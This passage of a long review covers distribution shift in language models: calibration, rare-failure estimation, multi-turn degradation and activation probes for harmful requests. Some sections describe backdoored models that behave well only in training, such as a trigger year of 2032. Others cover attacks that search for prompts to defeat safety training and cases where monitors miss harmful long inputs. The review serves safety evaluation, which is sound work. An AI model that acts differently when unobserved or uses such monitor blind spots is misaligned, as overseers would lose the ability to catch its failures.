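After a shift, BASC with a trained predictor still had lower error than uncorrected probabilities, though only slightly lower in maths. Its average error, including tests across groups of languages, was 0.110, compared with 0.175 for uncorrected probabilities. In maths, correcting only the token probabilities gave worse results than leaving them uncorrected once the dataset changed. Zollo and colleagues note that BASC's formal guarantee, which covers self-consistency rather than correctness, no longer holds after a shift.

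The shift did not affect the method of making 100 attempts at each question, because that method has no correction that could go out of date. But this shift was only between the practice questions and the test questions, and both are the sort of school maths and trivia that the models' training probably covered. If training left a model with one firm wrong answer, all 100 attempts could agree on it. For example, the models with cutoffs from 2005 to 2009 that named "George W." as the winner of four later elections might well have looked very consistent.

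Developers also correct confidence with a single fitted temperature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a temperature fitted on one subject rarely suits another, so they fine-tune the model instead. They train on log loss as usual, but adjust the form of the loss to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. They report well-calibrated models, with the clearest advantage on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. However, all four models they used were overconfident to begin with. Pushing every prediction towards uncertainty would presumably make an underconfident model worse, such as the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on step-by-step maths.

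### Forecasts of growth that stops

On one kind of forecast, more capable models give worse warnings than less capable ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the start of a series of numbers and collected each forecast as five quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. They scored the whole spread of each forecast and compared the scores with an index of general capability, for models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6.

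In 50 simulated epidemics, the models saw 60 steps of exponential growth. An intervention later cut transmission, and cases fell. The rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between capability and forecast quality was −0.62. When growth was linear and ended in the same sort of drop, the correlation was +0.61. So a sudden break reverses the usual advantage of capable models only if the growth before it is faster than linear.

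The forecasts fail in the upper quantiles. More capable models detect exponential growth more reliably and project it further, which raises the top of their forecast range but leaves the bottom unchanged. When the outcome falls below the 90% quantile, the penalty on that quantile is a tenth of the difference. If the outcome is 100 cases, the penalty is 90 for a quantile of 1,000 and 9,990 for a quantile of 100,000.

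This may not be a real mistake. Every simulated epidemic ended in decline, so any forecast that allowed for continued growth lost points, even if it was sensible given the first 60 numbers. Merrill and colleagues found similar results for COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, but they had picked those cases because the growth was known to have ended. Their measles data are less open to this objection because they cover every usable season in US states from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 in all, with no selection on severity. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

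They also compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Greater size and tuning each made the long-range forecasts worse after a crash. Tuning did more damage to the larger model, making the score at least ten times worse on 63% of the series, compared with 41% for the smaller model.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped for COVID-19, where it reversed the effect, but did nothing for hyperinflation, even though models asked directly about those episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

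Common tests would not reveal any of this. On questions about a simulated strategy game, more capable models tended to make worse long-range forecasts of a quantity (a correlation of −0.42 between capability and forecast quality) but better yes-or-no forecasts about the same games (+0.45). The penalty for a wrong yes-or-no forecast is bounded, so it doesn't measure how far off the top of the range was. A model could be well calibrated about whether a number will pass some threshold and still give a misleading forecast of how large it might get.

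### What models claim to know about recent events

A tuned model can also put its uncertainty into words. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these statements reflect where a model's knowledge ends. They collected 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar figures from 1999 to 2026. Each multiple-choice question listed every possible value twice, once labelled as known and once as a guess. To measure knowledge, they counted only facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's number, plus interest-rate decisions weighted so that always answering "unchanged" did no better than guessing. Guessing gets about 27% of these right.

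They treated a model's knowledge as ending in the last quarter when its accuracy was more than halfway from chance to its level for 2015 to 2020. The table shows how often each model responded that it did not know an answer, and how often it gave the correct value for those same facts when asked only for the value.

| Model | Denials before the end | Right despite denial | Denials after the end | Right despite denial |
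|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

A model's claims about what it knows give good warning of events after the cutoff for three of the four models. GPT-5 denied knowing every one of the 231 later facts, and its claims stopped in the same quarter as its knowledge, but it also raised a great many false alarms on older facts. Llama-3.3-70B is the exception. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for seven more quarters, until early 2023. Two smaller Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of all the facts but got only 36% or 37% right. The exact dates depend on the threshold the researchers choose. A different threshold widens the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims from one quarter to six.

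The claims also depend on the prompt's wording. When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before the event, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Qian and colleagues were concerned with people who test trading strategies on past data, for whom the danger is a model's hidden memory of the outcome. For distribution shift, the more important limitation is that every question included a date. A model can learn to be cautious about questions dated 2026, but a question such as which team Lionel Messi plays for has no date to prompt that caution.

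### A shift of the model's own making

During training, a model predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote. When it generates text, each token it picks becomes part of the context for the next one. Its contexts then come from its own distribution instead of P, and the difference between the two grows as the text gets longer.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this with a definition from earlier work. A model is entropy calibrated if its average log loss on its own text, which is its entropy, equals its average log loss on human text:

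average of log 1/M(y) over texts y by the model = average of log 1/M(y) over texts y by people

If the left side is larger, the model's predictions are less certain when it generates text than its performance on human text justifies, and its output tends to become incoherent. If the left side is smaller, the output tends to become repetitive.

Cao and colleagues had base models from four families continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while their entropy on their own text kept rising.

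Small errors are enough to cause this. Suppose each token has one chance in a thousand of being odd enough to derail what follows. After 1,000 tokens, 37% of texts are still on track, and after 5,000 fewer than 1% are. An earlier theorem shows that if the model's KL divergence from human text is ε, the gap between entropy and log loss at step t is at most ε + √(εt). For long texts the second term dominates, so the limit is about ten times as large for a text a hundred times as long.

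Larger models make fewer errors per token, so one might hope that scale solves the problem. To see how fast, Cao and colleagues analysed a toy model that derails whenever it emits a token it saw exactly once in training. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of the word ranked i is proportional to 1/iᵅ. After training on m tokens, the chance of emitting such a rare token is proportional to

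m^(1/α − 1)

For computer code, where the measured α is about 1.5, a thousand times more data cuts the chance of a new word by a factor of ten. For stories, where α is about 1.1, the same increase only halves it. The model learns old rare words from the added data, but that data also contains new ones.

Real models behaved much as the toy model predicted. In the newer families, the gap scaled as model size to the power of about −0.13 on articles and stories and −0.35 on code. Going from half a billion to 72 billion parameters would roughly halve the gap on prose and cut it to about a sixth on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on prose. Three datasets are too few to establish the link with word frequencies. The makers of most of these models also haven't published their training data, so the models may differ in more than size.

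Language models still produce long, coherent text because developers reduce the entropy by other means. They lower the temperature, exclude improbable tokens, or tune the model to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both raised the log loss on human text. The two-token example shows why. Halving the temperature of the 75/25 model turns it into the overconfident 90/10 model and lowers its entropy from 0.81 to 0.47 bits. Its loss rises from 0.81 to 0.94 on the familiar source and from 1.60 to 2.53 on the reversed source, so the adjustment that steadies long text also increases the loss after a shift.

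It can also weaken a warning. In an untreated base model, rising entropy is a sign that the text is going wrong. The largest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had the opposite fault, with entropy below their log loss, and such a model may stay confident while its text goes wrong.

Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Their procedure lowers each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the model's later predictions would be if it chose that token. This steers the model away from tokens that lead to derailment without penalising every rare word. The procedure removes most of the gap without raising the log loss, but it is impractical because it needs a separate trained predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary. Those predictors learn from familiar text, so the proof doesn't extend to a shift in the prompts.

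### Which shifts raise an alarm

These signals work best under covariate shift. A new language or an unfamiliar style changes the text the model reads, and comparing the model's loss on that text with a reference model's loss often reveals the change. When a prompt includes an explicit date past the training cutoff, most large tuned models respond that they lack the information.

Label shift may not show in any single input. When fewer of the clinic's reports mention fever, each report still looks ordinary. A test on a whole batch could detect the change but not identify its cause.

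Without the outcomes, no alarm based on a model's computations can detect a pure concept shift, because a model with fixed weights computes exactly the same numbers for the same contexts as it did before the change.

The rare marker is a tiny covariate shift. If a model had learned that the marker appears in one in a billion documents, the marker would add about 21 nats to its loss. If the figures in *DetectRL-X* are in nats, as is usual, the total loss on ordinary human passages of 512 tokens has a standard deviation of about 217 nats, so the marker's effect would be lost in normal variation. The unusual continuation that follows would not stand out either, because the model that writes it assigns it a high probability. A copy of the model from before the fine-tuning or poisoning might assign it a very low probability, which is a reason for developers to keep one.

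An opponent who can query the alarm has an even easier task, because they can search for contexts where the model fails while its loss and confidence look normal. The abstention methods described earlier keep their guarantees against such an opponent by comparing rival models on the inputs the opponent chose, and a single model's probabilities can't provide that comparison.

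## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A model's own probabilities often give no warning of a failure, so developers test models before release. If a model fails on a share f of inputs, the chance that n independent test inputs include no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn) when f is small. That chance drops to 5% when fn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million such tests, this upper limit is about three failures per million inputs, which would be 3,000 a day for a system that handles a billion inputs a day.

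The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If a shift makes some inputs up to r times as common, the bound rises to 3r/n. With a million tests without a failure and an r of 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. For the rare marker, where r was 500 million, the bound is far above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

Better estimates need more information than a count of failures, such as how close the model came to failing on each input.

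### Rare tokens in small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies a version of this problem with known answers. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model output a particular target token. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and they always output the highest-scoring token. The tokens of each input were drawn independently, using one of eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish text, or Python code ending in a colon.

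To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per recipe. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so simple sampling would nearly always miss the target and give an estimate of zero.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a new distribution in which the target is more common, then corrects for the change with the reweighting identity. Suppose one input in ten million produces the target, and the new distribution makes every such input 1,000 times as likely. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain about 6.5 successes on average. Each counts as a thousandth of a success, so dividing the weighted total by the sample size gives about one in ten million, the true rate.

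Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. The simpler method calculates how much each token raises the target's score on average, and makes the helpful tokens more frequent at each position. It misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when a model outputs the target only if the last two tokens match. The other method is a random walk that replaces one token at a time and favours replacements that raise the target's score.

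Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

### Extrapolating from activations

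The other family looks at the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and needs no successful input. The main method, quadratic logit decomposition, has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the final step, which converts them into a score for each token.
2. Rescale these vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their components are uncorrelated.
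3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would give the target token the highest score. If the activations followed a bell curve, this would be the likeliest way for the target to appear.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial vectors, and compute the share of them that would produce the target.

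With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations of part and remainder, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. Suppose the target appears only when the part and the remainder both take unusual values, each with a chance of one in 10,000. If the two are independent, the target's probability is one in 100 million. The sample would contain about 6.5 unusual parts and 6.5 unusual remainders, probably never in the same vector. Combining them gives about 43 successes in 4.3 billion, which matches the true probability. But if the unusual values always occurred together, the true probability would be one in 10,000, and the estimate would be far too low. Rescaling removes correlation between the part and the remainder, but they can still depend on each other in other ways.

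The table gives the average loss of each method. The loss penalises a tenfold underestimate about five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
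| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, and its random-walk version did better than the other on the two larger models. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with a larger compute budget but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption limited its accuracy.

This ranking depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester wouldn't have those probabilities. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition overestimated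 their probabilities.

They also tried a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-100-million chance is the product of eight one-in-ten chances. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the estimate. This method came first or tied for first when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Some of the activations the new method reaches may not correspond to any real text.

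### Why estimate something that never happens in training?

Wu and Hilton's main reason for estimating such rare failures is distribution shift, especially shift chosen by an adversary. Their hardest case is a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

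Testers can't sample future text, but they could define a very wide input distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe under it. If no input is more than a trillion times as likely in deployment as under the wide distribution, then a catastrophe rate below one in 10¹⁵ under the wide distribution guarantees a rate below one in 1,000 in deployment. Testers would have to define a catastrophe strictly enough that random text couldn't cause one by accident.

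Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Training against an estimate based on activations might reduce failures that no search had found. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, had already proposed estimating rare failures without running the model on concrete inputs, partly because adversarial training might miss a model that hides its behaviour.

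*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs no inputs through the network. It starts with the mean and covariance of the input distribution and calculates how these and higher-order statistics change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks had random weights, and the inputs were random noise with a simple mathematical form. The method has not yet been shown to work on a trained language model.

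### Rare answers to a single prompt

Most deployed models sample tokens at random, so a failure can also be a rare response to an ordinary prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-tuned models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once when it sampled 10,000 answers to each.

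To estimate these probabilities with less computation, they altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and reweighted them. This method matched the results of simple sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also improve on simple sampling, but use only the original model. They regularly shift computation towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in failure.

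Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. The paraphrases were not designed to get past the safety training. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of the 25 paraphrases it was 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be too low by a factor of about 200,000 for another wording with the same meaning.

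### Forecasting from the worst scores

Near misses in a small test can also help to forecast the worst failure in a large deployment. For each test prompt, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line:

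log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + b

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed. This extrapolation is based on extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the line is straight for the shape assumed here.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

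Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the single worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. They assumed throughout that the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution.

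Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that such forecasts usually overestimate risk, but can underestimate it if the test misses a rare, dangerous group of inputs. If the group makes up 0.15% of inputs, a test of 100 inputs will probably include none from the group, while a deployment of 2,000 will include about three. The fitted line then describes only the safer inputs.

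Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a pool of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and update the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Models often became more predictable by getting worse, so the researchers blocked updates that would raise a prompt's risk.

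They tried this on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with a secret password in its instructions. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and a few contained text optimised to succeed. On passwords that were new to the model, the new method reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold, while ordinary fine-tuning against leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. Both methods made leaks extremely unlikely, but the new one changed the model's other predictions far less. Forecast accuracy improved less in a brief test on an 8-billion-parameter model. The training pool included the optimised prompts, so the result covers only a kind of failure the researchers already knew how to cause.

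### The worst subgroup of a given size

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) estimate a model's worst average loss on any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data, instead of extrapolating a tail. The developer chooses the attributes that define subgroups, such as a user's age or a prompt's length, but doesn't have to list the subgroups. The worst average loss equals the average loss over the share α of the data with the highest expected loss given those attributes.

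In the earlier example of a model that always assigns 90% probability to its answer, the model is wrong on 9.1% of common cases and on all of the rare cases, which make up 1% of the data. If the attributes distinguish the two kinds of case, the worst error rates are:

| Smallest subgroup allowed | Worst error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% of the data | 100% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 14% |
| All of it | 10% |

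One can also choose an acceptable loss and find the smallest size at which no subgroup exceeds it. Here, the error rate is at most 20% on any subgroup with at least a twelfth of the data. So it stays within 20% after any shift that makes no case more than 12 times as common, as long as the error rate on each kind of case stays the same. If the chosen attributes didn't distinguish rare cases from common ones, the estimate would be 10% at every subgroup size, which would hide the danger.

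The expected loss for each combination of attributes is unknown, so Li and colleagues train a model on part of the data to predict it. They then average the highest predictions on the rest and correct for the model's errors. Very small subgroups still require too many examples. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that estimating the average loss over the worst share α can take about 1/α times as many examples as estimating the overall average equally well. For a subgroup the size of the marker's, 1/α is a billion.

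### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All these methods need either an input distribution that testers can define or sample from, or a tail that follows the same pattern beyond the observed data. An adversary can choose prompts from outside the testers' distribution and search for ones that break the pattern. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, a case their experiments don't cover. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as bounds on harm under arbitrary prompts.

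Even a very wide input distribution gives little protection against an attacker. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over 20-token prompts gives each prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. An attacker who sends a single failing prompt over and over makes it 10⁹⁴ times as common, so testers would need an estimate below 10⁻⁹⁴ to rule the attack out. Attackers can also search much more efficiently than by guessing at random, which would take about a billion attempts at a failure rate of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton adapted their random walk from one such search algorithm, which finds prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

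## Observation: failures in deployed systems, and how long they last

Estimates of rare failures depend on assumptions about the inputs a system will receive. Researchers can also test finished systems on the kinds of input users actually send, including kinds that were probably scarce in training. Inputs can become unfamiliar over time, as they did for the models trained on dated text, but a request can also have an unfamiliar form.

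### Requests spread over several messages

People often begin a conversation with a vague request and add the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on conversations of this kind. They took six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and maths problems, from existing tests that give all the necessary information in one message. They split each task into pieces, and another language model simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per message. Each model attempted each task ten times.

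In an example from Laban and colleagues, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. The user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will probably say three hours, and must later abandon it.

The models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole task at once, even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations. In those, a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt. To check that the rewording hadn't caused the drop, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message.

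Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers defined a model's aptitude on a task as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. These measures can exaggerate the contrast on tasks scored only as right or wrong. If a model goes from solving a problem in all ten runs to solving it in six, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

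The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then rely on it. Their mistakes became part of the context, much as a base model's odd tokens do when it generates a long text.

The committee that gave this work an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, attributed the problem to distribution shift, since most training data are plain text or single exchanges, while people use the models in longer conversations (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). The committee also mentioned a concern that the tested models were dated.

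Laban's team has since tested newer models, from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. The researchers suggest asking the model to summarise the requests so far and starting a new conversation from the summary, which returns the task to the familiar single-message form.

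Laban suspects that models do worse in real conversations, because the simulated users were simple and never changed their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulated users who did. Models lost up to about 30% of their single-message accuracy, which is no worse than the average loss Laban found, though the tasks and models were different. On a software repair test, several models, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls or ran out of time.

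Real patients wrote the questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test of medical conversations. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5 lost about half its lead. However, follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, a problem Laban's design avoids by using the same task in both forms.

### Classifiers that read a model's activations

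Developers sometimes use a second predictor to monitor the first. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and judge whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. They trained most of the probes on short requests and some multi-turn conversations, but no long inputs, and chose each probe's alarm threshold using only short inputs. The test included inputs of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each classifier missed.

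| Classifier | Short inputs | Long inputs | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: plain average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Probe: weighted average over tokens | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Probe: highest average in any ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 26% |
| Probe: weighted average, with long inputs in training | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 9% | 6% | 14% |

Averaging fails on long inputs because it dilutes the evidence. In a million-token input, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes a ten-thousandth of a plain average. Taking the highest window score avoids this, since harmless text elsewhere can't lower the maximum. But the weighted-average and window probes were almost equally good on short inputs, so a test on short inputs would not have revealed that the weighted-average probe would miss 88% of harmful long inputs and the window probe 3%.

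A probe that judges an input by its highest-scoring tokens can fail in the opposite direction, because a longer input has more tokens that could score high. One such probe caught every harmful long input but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

Adding long inputs to the training data fixed the weighted-average probe, but training took 22 times the resources. Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. Those examples were synthetic and came from a different distribution than the test conversations, so training on a format doesn't guarantee good results on every input in that format.

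Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to do the same task, did better on both kinds of input than most of the probes trained without long inputs. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 11% of the harmful short inputs and 55% of the harmful long ones. A monitor, whether a small probe or another language model, can therefore fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the system it monitors.

### Fifty findings, tested again

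*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating such failures as permanent. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less remained. For example, a finding of a 40-point gap in accuracy would expire once the gap fell to 8 points.

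By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted, and 6% had become stronger. The expired findings include trouble counting letters and finding facts in the middle of long texts. In 2023, 55% of the citations in literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fake, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any.

The most direct test of unfamiliar inputs in the set is arithmetic in other number bases, where the rules stay the same but the notation changes. In base 7, for example, the digits run from 0 to 6, so 5 + 4 is written 12 (one seven and two ones). Earlier models did worse in such bases than in decimal, which is far more common in text, but this finding no longer holds.

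The reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one order may fail to recall it in the other, has weakened but not disappeared. Search Engine Journal's *Google: Subject/Object Entity Order Affects AI Answers*, an account of a Google study, gives the example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Training on that sentence makes "Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis", but it doesn't directly make "Oasis" more probable after a question about the Boardwalk. In the study, leading models had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them, and reversing the order made recall harder. The models could still recognise the reversed answer in a multiple-choice question, so at least some of these failures don't come from missing knowledge. Queen and Zou also classify the difficulty with multi-turn instructions as weakened,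 which fits the modest improvement in Laban's retest.

One of the three findings that grew stronger is that models choose random numbers unevenly. Root.cz's *AI si vždy z čísel mezi 1 a 10 vybere 7* reports that six current models, including GPT-6, all chose 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, forty fresh copies of one Claude model all chose 37 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. The request is familiar, but the ideal response is an even spread of probabilities, which human text doesn't contain because people favour certain numbers. Tuning may exaggerate the preference, much as rewarding correct guesses turned a 60% chance of heads into certainty. When the Claude copies could run a command, their choices were spread about as evenly as dice rolls.

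These percentages don't apply to failures in general, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which developers were especially likely to know about and fix. The trend lines also average over models, so a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models.

### Better generalization or broader training?

Models may have improved because they generalize better to inputs unlike their training data, or because developers added such inputs to the training data. Both could be true, but only better generalization would help with kinds of input that nobody has thought to include.

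Some evidence favours broader training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained several open models on tasks split over several messages and recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. Four methods that left the models' weights unchanged recovered little or nothing. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson describes AI companies as "producing models that respond to observed problems". If he is right, a failure is less likely to persist once it has been published.

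According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, models stopped overcomplicating simple maths problems about six weeks after a paper described this behaviour. That is little time to read the paper, collect data and train a new model, which suggests that the improvement was not a direct response to the paper. It may have come from better generalization, although developers might also have noticed the problem themselves.

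Step-by-step reasoning is a third route that combines elements of the other two. A model can add two base-7 numbers by converting them to decimal and converting the sum back, so every step is familiar even if the whole problem is new. Similarly, in Google's study, letting models reason before answering cut the share of facts they couldn't recall to 11% or 12%. Such reasoning takes extra computation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports an average of 7,391 tokens for base-7 multiplication and 2,702 for decimal addition, though only part of that gap is due to notation, because multiplication takes more work in any base.

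Researchers could test the two readings by finding many failures in today's models, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. If the private failures faded as quickly as the published ones, a direct response to publication couldn't explain why they faded. Developers might still have added similar data by chance, so this test would rule out only the narrowest version of the second reading.

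Another approach is to vary problems without changing their difficulty. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with natural variations of simple problems. A test of number bases might compare base 7 with a base that papers rarely mention, or assign the digits new symbols. A model that had learned place value should do about equally well on all versions, while one that had practised on published examples should do better on base 7. Using new problems isn't enough, because they may be harder, as the puzzles posted after April 2026 might have been.

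*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tasks in three invented worlds with altered laws of physics. It found that all three models tended to claim more than they had established. But each model had only five trials per world, and the two judges were models from the same families as two of those tested. The paper presents its results as a description of these 45 trials, not an estimate of how often such errors occur.

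The clearest test would be to train two copies of a model, one on data with every mention of other number bases removed. The Python test of talkie and other period models comes close to this for programming. Their improvement with scale points to some generalization, but models trained on code did far better, which suggests that coverage mattered much more. Deciding what to remove is difficult, however, because a model that had never seen base 7 could still learn a lot from binary numbers, or from clocks, which carry at 60.

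### Failures that observation misses

A failure becomes a widely cited finding only if researchers can reproduce it with a modest number of prompts, so the list of 50 findings would never have included Model B's behaviour after the rare marker. All 50 could expire while that behaviour stayed the same. Testing the same prompts on newer models gives no information about other inputs, and even a long record of use without failures gives only an upper limit, like the one described earlier for repeated tests.

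Fixed prompts also measure malicious shifts poorly. Queen and Zou list susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, among the weakened findings. This shows that newer models better resist the attacks in the original tests, but a real attacker would search for new prompts that work on the current model. The success rate of the old prompts could therefore fall to zero while the model remained easy to attack.

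User reports add information that laboratory tests lack, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed. A fluent false answer may look like a correct one, and outsiders usually don't know how many answers a system gave. The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. UA.News quotes the medical AI researcher Maxim Topaz, who warned that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If the share of fake references fell from 55% to 1% while the number of references people requested grew a hundredfold, the number of fakes would almost double.

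### Diagnosis without the training data

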